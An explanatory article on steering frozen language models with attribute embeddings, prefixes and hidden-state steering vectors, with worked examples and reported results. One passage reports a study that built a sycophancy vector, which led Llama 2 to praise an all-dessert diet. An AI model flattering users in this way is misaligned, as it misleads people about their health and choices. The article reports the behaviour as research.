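# Steering language model output with attribute embeddings, and the ethics of controlling what models say

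## How a language model chooses words and where an attribute can enter

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are large neural networks, which perform long chains of arithmetic using billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on very large collections of text. A trained model can write a plausible continuation of almost any passage, but the person running it often also wants the text to have a particular property, called an attribute, such as a business topic or a cheerful tone.

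Steering is one family of methods for giving a model's output a desired attribute. These methods alter the model's internal vectors (lists of numbers) or its word scores as it writes. The model is called frozen because its weights stay exactly as training left them. An attribute embedding is the vector, or set of vectors, that represents the attribute.

In *Attribute Alignment*, Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) gave GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, only the words "The issue focused on", and it continued with a 2008 appeals court decision involving restaurant menus. With an attribute embedding for "business" added, the continuation was about regulations that stop banks from moving money across borders. With one for "positive", it was about dialogue being "more effective than banal reactions", which is positive but stilted. A classifier picked the samples that best showed each attribute, so a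 typical sample would show the attribute less clearly.

The same four words are enough to illustrate the whole computation. We will use them with three requests: write about business (a topic), mention the Eiffel Tower (an entity), and sound positive (a tone).

### From four words to the fifth

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation and that most language models still use. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. In GPT-2, each word of the prompt is one token, but a rarer word like "Eiffel" takes several.

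The model stores a vector, called an input embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. It first looks up the embedding for each of the four words, which gives four vectors. Older models then add a position vector to each embedding to encode word order. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that current models typically add position information later, during the attention step.

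The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer updates a hidden state h in two steps, which Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write more or less like this:

h′ = h + attention(hidden states of this token and all earlier ones)

next h = h′ + feed-forward(h′)

Both steps add to what was already there, and a steering vector is just one more term in that sum.

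The feed-forward step treats each token on its own. Attention is where tokens affect one another. For each token, the layer multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "on", the layer compares that token's query q with the key k of every token so far by taking a dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results). A large dot product means a close match. The layer turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and then takes a weighted sum of the values v:

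output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. If "issue" gets a weight of 0.6, six tenths of its value vector goes into the sum. A mask keeps each token from drawing on later ones. Models run many of these attention heads in parallel. Software usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) points out that earlier tokens affect future predictions only through this store, so anything that enters it can influence every later word.

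After the last layer, the hidden state at "on" serves as a context vector c. The model holds an output word embedding e for each vocabulary token (in some models these are the same vectors as the input embeddings), and the dot product of c with a token's embedding is that token's logit, or score. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. In the notation of Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, the probability of token v is:

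P(v) = exp(c·e_v) / Σᵤ exp(c·e_u)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, "a", "whether" and "banks", with invented logits of 3, 2 and 1. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the logit for "banks" changes all three probabilities, to 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42.

The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature, or can limit the draw to the few most likely candidates. When a user asks for the capital of Australia, a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability but also gives some to Melbourne and Sydney. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) observes that a random draw will therefore sometimes be wrong even though the model's top candidate is right. The program adds the chosen token to the text and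 repeats the computation for the next one.

### The attribute as a condition

An ordinary model supplies p(next token | text so far), where the bar means "given". Multiplying these probabilities together, one per token, yields the probability of a whole text. The task is to replace them with

p(next token | text so far, attribute)

so that the same prompt leads to different text depending on the attribute.

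The three requests affect this formula differently. A positive tone can show in almost any word, while a business topic shows mainly in the nouns and verbs. The Eiffel Tower only has to be mentioned once, so that request is a condition on the whole passage. After "The issue focused on", for example, "the" is a good next token because the passage can still mention the Tower two sentences later.

Bayes' rule gives another way of writing the target, and Dathathri and colleagues built their method on it:

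p(text | attribute) ∝ p(text) × p(attribute | text)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the ordinary model, which favors fluent text. The second is a classifier's estimate of how likely a text is to have the attribute. Their method slightly changes the stored keys and values at every step to raise the second factor, and they warn that it soon produces unrealistic text unless the first factor is also kept high. For example, a passage that repeats "wonderful" forty times might score very well for positivity. Every kind of steering involves some version of this trade-off between the attribute and fluency.

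### Three places to change a frozen model

An attribute can enter at the attention store, as extra keys and values placed in front of those for "The". Every later token can then attend to them, as if another word had come first. Yu and colleagues got the results above this way. They trained a small network to convert the model's own vectors for "business" into compatible keys and values.

An attribute can also enter at the hidden states. A hidden state h becomes h + αv, where v is a steering vector for a concept such as the Eiffel Tower and α is the steering strength. The remaining layers process the altered state as they would any other, so grammar and context still influence which words the model produces.

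The last place an attribute can enter is the output, where one can change the logits directly, as with "banks" above, or change the output word embeddings that produce them. LM-Steer, by Han and colleagues, changes the embeddings with a learned matrix. Some learning helps because a crude method, such as a fixed bonus on the first token of "Eiffel", applies just as strongly in the middle of a verb phrase as where a name would fit.

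These methods are more similar to prompting, which means asking for the attribute in words, than they appear. Prompting adds tokens with their own hidden states, while a steering vector modifies existing hidden states, but both affect later words through attention. Zhu and Zhu prove that adding the right vector to one existing token gives exactly the same output as adding one prompt token, at a single attention head and with the surrounding hidden states held fixed. The proof requires a direction that changes how much attention the token receives without changing the value it contributes. It does not cover a whole model, and the match becomes harder to preserve with longer prompts.

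### What the alternatives cost

Before steering became common, the direct approach was to train a model with the attribute in its input. Keskar and colleagues at the software company Salesforce trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-weight model, this way in 2019. They put control codes, short labels such as "Wikipedia", "Horror" or "Reviews", in front of the training text, so the model learned p(text | code) from the start. Given the opening "A knife", the Horror code produced a passage with a scream and a spider, and the Reviews code produced a satisfied customer's review with a rating of 4.0. Users could request a positive tone with a review rating. They could also specify an entity with a made-up web address, because many training documents began with their addresses.

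It worked, but it required a full training run on 140 gigabytes of text, which took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of Google's specialized chips. The codes were also fixed in advance, so anyone who wanted a kind of control that the training labels did not supply would have had to train again.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, which updates its weights. This takes less computation than starting over, though Dathathri and colleagues count 345 million trainable numbers for the medium-sized GPT-2, against roughly a thousand per attribute for their own classifiers. Later techniques reduce the computation considerably by training only a small fraction of the weights. Fine-tuning can also change more than intended. Yu and colleagues note that a model fine-tuned on product reviews to sound positive tends to write product reviews, whatever the prompt.

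Prompting requires no training, only the ability to send the model text. Its weakness, according to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026), is that it is sensitive to the wording of the request and the order of any examples.

| Method | What changes | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Trial and error over wording | Text input |
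| Fine-tuning | Some or all weights | Example texts, training hardware, possible loss of other abilities | Weights, and the means to train them |
| Control codes | Training data and weights | A full training run | The entire training process |
| Extra vectors to attend to | Stored keys and values | Training a small add-on | The attention store, plus the model's internals during training |
| Steering vector | Hidden states | Usually a set of example texts, sometimes training | Hidden states |
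| Changes at the output | Output word embeddings or logits | Nothing for a fixed bonus, training for a learned matrix | Output embeddings or logits |

Researchers in this field define their terms differently. In *AI Steerability 360*, which describes IBM's software toolkit, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) use "steering" for every method in the table that changes an existing model, including prompting and fine-tuning. Ostermann and colleagues reserve the word for changes to internal vectors. They class learned prefixes, which are closely related to the extra vectors that Yu and colleagues use, as an efficient kind of fine-tuning, even though the original weights stay frozen.

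Companies that make big chat products shape them mainly through training and system prompts rather than any of these steering methods. The training includes fine-tuning on example answers and human ratings, and system prompts are standing instructions placed before the user's message. Outside customers normally just send and receive text, so they cannot reach the hidden states. The company itself can steer those states, as can anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that prompting works better than hidden-state steering overall, although steering can match or beat it on the coarsest targets.

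### Why a direction might stand for an attribute

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a hidden state can make a sentence more cheerful. Under this hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. In the classic example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a single direction represents gender. If positivity also has a direction, moving a hidden state along it should make the text more positive.

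Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why training might produce such directions. Since each logit is a dot product, softmax implies that

log [P(king) / P(queen)] = c·(e_king − e_queen)

Some contexts leave gender open. If the odds of male against female in these contexts are the same whatever else the text is about, then "king" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" must have the same dot product with every such context vector. The two differences must therefore point the same way within the space that those contexts span. Constant odds is a strong assumption, but Jiang and colleagues also show that the differences line up without it in a simplified version of training where the context vectors are held fixed.

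This is still a hypothesis, and there is no settled explanation for why the theory doesn't fully match the experiments. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proofs cover only the last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions, and the most effective steering, in the middle layers.

The evidence also varies from feature to feature. Sentiment has a direction in several models, and so does the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Days of the week, however, lie on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit sums lie on a spiral. One study found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives, apparently because companies and their executives appear together less often in training text. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a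 small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, a linear test was correct only 62 to 75 percent of the time when discs were classed as black or white, but 99 percent of the time when they were classed as "mine" or "yours".

These counterexamples refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues want every claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. That seems right. In practice, a direction that works for "positive" in one model is poor evidence that another model has a direction for the Eiffel Tower.

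The word "linear" is also ambiguous. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the name covers several separate claims, including that a constant offset turns one concept into another and that a weighted sum of a hidden state's numbers reveals whether a concept is present. The second claim can hold without the first. A test can detect positive sentiment in hidden states even if the model doesn't use that information to pick words, and steering depends on the model using it.

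Ostermann and colleagues reply that steering requires only some layer at which adding a vector has a predictable effect, even if the hypothesis doesn't hold everywhere. This claim is more modest, and experiments can test it case by case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives reasons to test each case: directions can change between layers and between languages, and steering along one usually affects others.

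## Attribute embeddings that the model attends to

To produce GPT-2's passage about bank regulations, Yu and colleagues learned an attribute embedding from labeled text and placed it before the prompt. The model attends to the embedding as it generates each word, which steers the text toward the topic. The method doesn't rely on an existing direction for "business" inside the model.

### From the word "business" to extra keys and values

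A simpler method is to type the attribute before the prompt, as in "business The issue focused on". Ordinary text seldom starts like this, and GPT-2 handles it badly. Yu and colleagues typed "positive" or "negative" before 15 short prompts such as "The chicken" and "Once upon a time". A classifier gave the requested sentiment an average score of 52.2 percent, compared with 49.2 percent, roughly chance, when no attribute was used. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text (lower is more fluent), rose from 37.8 to 57.5.

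Attribute Alignment keeps the word but changes how it enters. The frozen model first reads "business" on its own. At every layer this produces a key Kₐ and a value Vₐ, as any token would. A small network F, made of two linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, transforms these vectors. The program then places the results before the prompt's own keys and values:

K′ = [F(Kₐ); K₍:t₎]  and  V′ = [F(Vₐ); V₍:t₎]

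The semicolon means "followed by", and :t stands for the tokens up to the current one. GPT-2 then runs as usual, except that the query at the word "on" is compared with five keys instead of four. The prompt's position numbers still start at zero.

Training changes only F. The program takes a text labeled "business", puts the transformed keys and values in front, and has the model predict each word from the words before it. The loss is

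L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | a, x₍<t₎)

where a is the attribute and xₜ is the token that actually came next. If the next word in a news story is "investors" and the model gives it a probability of 0.01, that word adds 4.6 to the loss. At a probability of 0.05 it would add only 3.0. The program works out which changes to F would lower the total, which means tracing the calculation back through the whole frozen model, and then adjusts F.

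### Separating the sentiment from the movie reviews

Anything that makes the training text easier to predict lowers this loss. Yu and colleagues took their positive and negative examples from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from movie reviews. Talking about actors and plots lowers the loss on these sentences, and so does sounding pleased, so F learns both. A second classifier, trained to recognize which collection a text came from, gave the steered output an average probability of 59.1 percent of being from the movie reviews, compared with 18.3 percent for unsteered GPT-2. Some of that increase may be classifier error, since strongly emotional sentences look more like reviews whatever they are about.

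The first remedy was a separate embedding d for the collection, with its own small network. Every training text gets d, but only some also get the attribute. d is meant to absorb the review style, so that leaving d out during generation removes that style. This raised the sentiment score from 52.6 to 68.9 percent, but the resemblance to movie reviews stayed high, at 62.1 percent.

The second remedy subtracts the style. The training data show what positive movie reviews look like, p(x | a, d), when the goal is positive text of any kind, p(x | a). Yu and colleagues approximate the goal with

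log p(x | a) ≈ log p(x | a, d) − λ log p(x | d)

where λ sets how much to subtract. Suppose that the next word could be "film" or "wonderful". With both embeddings present, the model gives them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.02. With the collection embedding alone, it gives them 0.04 and 0.005. (These numbers are invented.) "Film" is equally likely either way, so it says nothing about sentiment. With λ = 1, "wonderful" beats "film" by four to one. With λ = 0.1, "film" still leads, but its advantage shrinks from 2 to about 1.6.

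Full subtraction sounds better than it is. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | a, d) / p(x | d) = p(a | x, d) / p(a | d)

so with λ = 1 the score depends only on how strongly a text indicates the attribute, and no longer on whether the text is a likely one. Yu and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and chose 0.1. They also built the subtraction into training, with a loss that rewards the model for predicting reviews when both embeddings are present and penalizes it for predicting them from the collection embedding alone. With λ so small, the training change probably does most of the work.

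Resemblance to movie reviews fell to 24.1 percent and perplexity to 36.6, slightly better than unsteered GPT-2. The sentiment score also fell, to 64.5 percent, presumably because the subtraction removed some sentiment along with the style.

### How GeDi cancels the style

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) had already used a similar contrast to rescore the large model's candidates for the next token, without giving the model anything new to attend to. It does the rescoring with a smaller model trained with control codes like those in CTRL.

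At each step the small model runs twice, once with the desired code c and once with its opposite c̄. If both codes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) = p(x | c) / [p(x | c) + p(x | c̄)]

for the text x including a candidate token. The program then multiplies the large model's probability for that token by p(c | x) raised to a power ω, which is the steering strength. A small model trained on movie reviews might give "cinematic" a probability of 0.05 under both "positive" and "negative". Looking at that token alone, p(c | x) is 0.5 and "cinematic" gains nothing. A word with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.002 would score 0.91. Whatever the two codes have in common cancels, including the review style.

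The two runs cover the whole vocabulary at once, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for each candidate token. Krause and colleagues used a model with 345 million weights to guide a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. This took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the large model alone and 3.1 for PPLM, the Plug and Play method of Dathathri and colleagues.

### Several attributes at once, and attributes never trained on

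Attribute Alignment combines two attributes by placing both sets of transformed keys and values before the prompt. With the attributes "world" and "science", GPT-2 continued the prompt "The issue focused on" with an allegation that a White House science adviser had misstated data about global warming. The continuation fit both topics, but it gave the adviser the name of a real climate scientist who never held that post.

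Nothing in training ensures that embeddings work well together when they are placed side by side. Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain this problem geometrically in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*. An embedding trained alone pulls the model toward typical examples of its attribute. In their data, typical positive texts are movie reviews and typical sports texts are news reports, so a point halfway between them may not correspond to positive sports writing.

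Attribute Alignment can also take words it was not trained on, because F transforms the model's own vectors for a word instead of storing a separate vector for each label. "Military" was not among the training topics, but given that word, the model continued the same prompt with a question about whether servicemen and women could opt out of serving overseas. Yu and colleagues say that success depends heavily on the word and the prompt, and their evidence is mostly examples. One could feed in "Eiffel Tower", but their examples are broad topics and tones, so it is hard to tell how well a named landmark would work.

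GeDi can take new topics too. After training on four, it could steer toward others from a keyword.

### What the tests on GPT-2 showed

Yu and colleagues ran all their experiments on the medium-sized GPT-2, with texts of up to 40 tokens. Although that model is tiny by current standards, these 2021 results show the trade-offs clearly.

| Method | Requested sentiment (%) | Perplexity | Resemblance to movie reviews (%) |
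|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 49.2 | 37.8 | 18.3 |
| Attribute typed before the prompt | 52.2 | 57.5 | 18.9 |
| PPLM | 57.0 | 54.0 | 26.1 |
| GeDi | 40.0 | 63.5 | 26.3 |
| Attribute embedding alone | 52.6 | 40.2 | 59.1 |
| With collection embedding | 68.9 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| With collection embedding and subtraction | 64.5 | 36.6 | 24.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 78.8 | 55.6 | 92.2 |

The fine-tuned model produced the strongest sentiment, but nearly all its output read like a movie review. The full version of Attribute Alignment avoided this but scored 14 points lower on sentiment. The attribute embedding alone scored 52.6 percent, barely above typing the attribute word into the prompt and below PPLM's 57.0 percent, which contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that all their variants outperform PPLM and GeDi. Most of the method's improvement came from separating the review style from the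 sentiment.

GeDi's 40 percent is also suspicious, since it is worse than no steering. In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) re-tested twelve methods under the same conditions and measured 91.2 percent for GeDi on sentiment, with prompts that included those Yu and colleagues used. They ran GeDi with the largest GPT-2 and scored it with different classifiers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the 2021 comparison is weak evidence that Attribute Alignment controls sentiment better than GeDi.

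GeDi controlled topics better than Attribute Alignment even in 2021. With four topics from AG News, a collection of news articles, unsteered GPT-2 matched the requested topic 25.4 percent of the time, the full version of Attribute Alignment 64.8 percent, and GeDi 91.6 percent. Human raters saw a much smaller gap, giving Attribute Alignment 4.54 out of 5 for relevance and GeDi 4.75, probably because they read only selected samples. For each prompt and topic, a classifier picked the most relevant of ten texts in each run, while the automatic score averaged over all of them. The difference between the methods would therefore matter much more to someone who needs every draft to be on topic than to someone who can generate ten and keep the best.

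GeDi's accuracy came with repetition. Given the attribute "world", it often produced country names and words such as "Palestinian" whatever the prompt was about. Only 28 percent of its words were distinct, compared with 46 percent for Attribute Alignment.

Attribute Alignment worked less well on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories such as "village" and "album". It raised relevance from 6.6 to 32.2 percent, while fine-tuning reached 59.2 percent. Yu and colleagues suspect that some categories are hard to connect to the prompts. For example, it isn't obvious how to continue "Emphasised are" with something about an educational institution.

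The full method trained modestly faster than fine-tuning, taking 1,623 seconds instead of 1,847. Its larger advantage is in storage, because one small network covers all the attributes while the original model stays intact.

### Learning the vectors without starting from a word

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, drop the attribute word altogether. They place a short series of positions before the input and treat the keys and values there, at every layer, as numbers to learn. In their notation,

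hᵢ = P[i] if position i is in the prefix, and hᵢ = LM(zᵢ, h₍<i₎) otherwise

where P is the table of learned numbers, zᵢ is an ordinary token and LM is the frozen model. The prefix need not correspond to any real words.

Adjusting P directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang trained a smaller table together with a network that expands it into P. After training, they discarded the network and kept only P, which for one of their tasks came to about 250,000 numbers. A company could keep one copy of a model and a separate prefix for each user, trained only on that user's data.

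The prefix-tuning experiments covered tasks rather than tones or topics. Prefix-tuning learned 0.1 percent as many numbers as the model has weights and matched fine-tuning at turning tables into sentences. It scored lower at summarizing news articles, with 35.1 against 37.3 on a measure of overlap with human summaries. With little training data, it did better than fine-tuning on average.

For steering, the main difference from Attribute Alignment is that the user has to collect examples and train a new prefix for each new attribute, because a prefix trained for "business" contains nothing about "military". But a prefix can represent something that has no convenient name, such as one columnist's style.

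A soft prompt is a simpler variant that learns only the input embeddings and lets the model compute the keys and values at each layer. It can represent more than real words can because it isn't limited to the vocabulary. Li and Liang argue that it can represent less than a full prefix, which sets the vectors at every layer directly. The survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) notes that learned prefixes are sensitive to their starting values when data are scarce, and describes methods that start from a prompt in real words.

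### Learned embeddings in 2025 and 2026

Recent work uses larger models and training signals other than labeled text. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski et al., 2026) trains a token to have the same effect as a written instruction. The frozen model answers a question twice, once with an instruction such as "Answer in Spanish" and once with a single learned token in its place. Training adjusts the token's embedding until the model's next-word probabilities match in the two cases. It rotates through ten phrasings of each instruction so that the token doesn't depend on any one of them.

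Radevski and colleagues found that, on models with 3 to 14 billion weights, a single token worked about as well as the instruction it replaced. But when they placed several tokens side by side, the model followed all the requests less often than with written instructions, until they trained an extra token to join the others. The requests concerned language, length and formatting, which a program can check. The researchers left tone and style to future work.

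An embedding can also be trained on a definition. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) replaced every mention of the Eiffel Tower's name in its Wikipedia article with a new token. They then trained only that token's embedding to help Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, predict the article's text. Using the new token in place of the name, the model could answer questions about the Tower, summarize the facts and make a joke about it.

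Sastre and Rosá then invented an "Austral Tower" in Montevideo, with a 35-page article about it. The model learned that this was a major landmark in Uruguay but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. The Eiffel Tower embedding seems to have drawn on knowledge the model already had, whereas the model had no knowledge of the Austral Tower. The test used only ten handwritten prompts, but it is still a good reason not to use a single embedding to teach a model about a new product or person.

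Sastre and Rosá had more systematic evidence for a teaching style called recasting, which means correcting a language learner by repeating the sentence in its correct form without pointing out the mistake. They trained a token on eight definitions of recasting and tried it on 306 answers based on the writing of Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors.

| Instruction to the model | Recasts an answer with errors (%) | Corrects an answer without errors (%) |
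|---|---|---|
| No request to correct | 23.3 | 7.7 |
| The word "recasting" | 16.7 | 70.3 |
| The learned token | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| All eight definitions | 94.0 | 90.1 |

The word alone mostly led the model to point out mistakes openly. The full definitions produced the most recasts, but they also led the model to "correct" nearly everything. The token was less thorough than the definitions but interfered less with the prompt's other instructions. With the token, the model asked the required follow-up question 98 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent with the definitions.

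Prefixes can also become less effective as a text gets longer. In *LaPA²*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested learned topic prefixes on GPT-2 using Air-Decoding, which combines the prefixes through Bayes' rule much as GeDi does. Texts of 64 tokens were on topic 96.2 percent of the time, but texts of 512 tokens were on topic only 81.2 percent of the time. The second half of a long text scored worse than the first half.

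They attribute this to the softmax in attention, whose weights must add up to 1. If every token gets the same weight on average, a prefix of length m in a sequence of length l gets m/l of the total. A 20-token prefix therefore gets 20 percent in a 100-token sequence and 4 percent in a 500-token sequence. To counter this, they add α log(l/m) to the prefix's attention scores before the softmax. With α = 0.5, the prefix's share at 500 tokens rises from 4 to about 17 percent.

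This helped less than we would expect from the explanation. At 256 tokens, strengthening the prefix alone raised topic accuracy only from 87.0 to 87.4 percent. Strengthening attention to the prompt as well raised it to 89.1 percent, but also raised perplexity from 24.0 to 32.9. The gain was larger for a written prefix, "Very positive:", where sentiment accuracy rose from 68.1 to 76.9 percent. Diluted attention is probably part of the problem, but something else seems to matter more for learned topic prefixes. The 40-token texts in the Attribute Alignment tests were too short to show the effect.

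The re-test by Lorandi and Belz is the broadest comparison with prompting. It includes Prior CTG, a 2023 method that builds on learned prefixes for the medium-sized GPT-2. On sentiment, Prior CTG scored 92.6 percent and a prompted Llama 2, a model about 200 times larger, scored 90.7 percent. The gap was wide on topic, where Prior CTG scored 84.3 percent and Llama 2 scored 55.6 percent. Both did poorly when a text had to match the sentiment and the topic together, scoring 53.9 and 48.4 percent respectively.

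The topic result probably makes the prefixes look better than they are. All three classifiers used to score it were trained on AG News, which is also the usual training data for this kind of control. A method trained on those articles learns that "World" means international news, while a prompted model has to guess the meaning from the label. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions better. Lorandi and Belz found that most of the methods they re-tested did worse than the original papers had reported, so published scores for learned prefixes may also be too high.

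## Adding a steering vector to the hidden states

Learning an attribute embedding requires labeled text and training. A steering vector can take much less work to make. For the simplest kind, a program runs the frozen model once on each of several example texts and takes the difference between the resulting hidden states. It then adds this difference to the model's hidden states as the model generates text.

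### Computing a vector from examples

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Write contrast pairs. For a positive tone, one pair might be "The meal was wonderful" and "The meal was awful".
2. Run the model on every text and record the hidden state at one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Average the states from the positive texts, average those from the negative texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the steering vector v.
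4. During generation, add αv to the hidden states at a chosen layer, where α is the steering strength.

The smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers in each hidden state, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the positive texts give the states (2, 1) and (4, 1), and the negative texts give (1, 3) and (1, 1). The averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the steering vector v is (2, −1). If the model later reaches a token with the state (1, 2), a strength of 0.5 adds (1, −0.5) and moves the state to (2, 1.5). A strength of −0.5 moves it the other way, to (0, 2.5).

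The subtraction matters because a hidden state carries much more than tone. Both texts in the example pair describe a meal in the past tense, so the topic and tense appear in both averages and cancel. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used pairs of texts that contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, where they record the state. They built a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert at every meal. The model called this a great idea at a strength of 2, but at −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. Computing such a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor.

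Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of what the addition does to the output. They work with log odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behavior divided by the probability of its absence:

log odds = starting level + evidence from the prompt + shift from steering

The shift in the log odds of a behavior is the same for every prompt and proportional to the strength. If the log odds start at −4, a probability of 2 percent, raising them by 2 gives 12 percent, another 2 gives 50 percent, and another 2 gives 88 percent. Equal increases in strength have very unequal effects on the probability, so a behavior can seem to switch on suddenly. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, a statistical model fitted this way made predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual probabilities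 at strengths left out of the fitting. The task was to answer yes or no to statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, which is much simpler than writing a paragraph.

### From a gradient at every token to one subtraction

The Plug and Play method, PPLM, had no fixed vector. The change that Dathathri and colleagues make to the stored keys and values H at each token follows a gradient, the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest:

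ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(attribute | H + ΔH)

The exponent γ controls how much the gradient's size affects the step. The program repeats the step 3 to 10 times before picking each token. For a topic, a list of related words can serve as the classifier, which requires no training. To keep the text fluent, the program penalizes next-token probabilities that drift far from the unsteered model's and draws each token from a blend of the steered and unsteered probabilities. When steered toward a positive tone, GPT-2 continued "The potato" with "chip recipe you asked for!"

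These nudges fit the text written so far, but computing new ones at every token is slow. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) did the optimization before generation instead. For each target sentence, they looked for a single vector that would make the smallest GPT-2 write that sentence when added to its hidden states. This worked almost perfectly for sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia.

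A vector that makes the model produce a specific sentence gives a great deal of control, but it is not very useful, since anyone who can find the vector already has the sentence. Subramani and colleagues got a more useful result by finding vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant-review sentences and taking the difference of the two averages. Adding this difference at a strength of 1.5 changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". Steering from positive to negative worked less smoothly. "The taste is excellent!" stayed the same at a strength of 1, turned into a repetitive string about bitter taste at 1.5, and became "the taste is unpleasant" at 2.

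Activation Addition computes a steering vector without optimization. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the hidden states for "Hate" from those for "Love", and added the scaled difference to the hidden states near the start of the user's prompt. If one text in a pair is shorter, the program pads it so that the states line up token by token. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

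Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2 XL's texts containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. It also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings without making it worse on other sentences. Weddings may have been a lucky choice, though. Vectors for other one-word topics produced gains of only about 5 to 20 percent, and the vector for "art" did not reach even that.

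A vector made from a single pair of prompts also reflects unrelated differences between them. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling and in the phrases they usually belong to. Panickssery and colleagues reported that the one-pair method worked inconsistently across behaviors, and they averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce this noise. They also added the vector at every token after the prompt instead of at the prompt's start. This version, called the difference of means, is now the standard simple method.

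### How many examples, and which ones

Nobody has established the right number of pairs. Subramani and colleagues found that 10 sentences per class still gave competitive results. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large test collection for steering, used 144 texts per concept, half of which showed the concept. A language model wrote the positive texts for less than $0.00006 each, so cost is rarely a reason to use fewer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods and found that they differ sharply in how much of their effect they keep with less data, so a number that suits one method may be too small for another.

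Using more pairs removes random quirks, but it can't remove anything that all the positive texts share, such as the movie-review style that Yu and colleagues had to separate from sentiment. The easiest way to guard against this is to match the two texts in each pair.

Another approach gives better examples more weight. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, argue that a plain average mixes in unrelated concepts and that a few tokens dominate it. They score each example by estimating how training on it would change the model's preference between two completions. For instance, "she looked out the window and saw an elegant tall" could continue with "striding giraffe" or "soaring cloud". An example gets a high score for the giraffe concept if training on it would shift the model's preference toward the first completion. The scores differ between layers, so the same text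 can have a large weight at one layer and almost none at another.

This weighting worked better than earlier methods of the same family at suppressing toxic text, introducing objects and making answers more truthful. Those methods scale each number in the hidden state as well as shifting it, so the result may not fully apply to simple addition. The scoring also requires computing gradients through the model for every example, so it loses much of the simplicity that makes a difference of means attractive.

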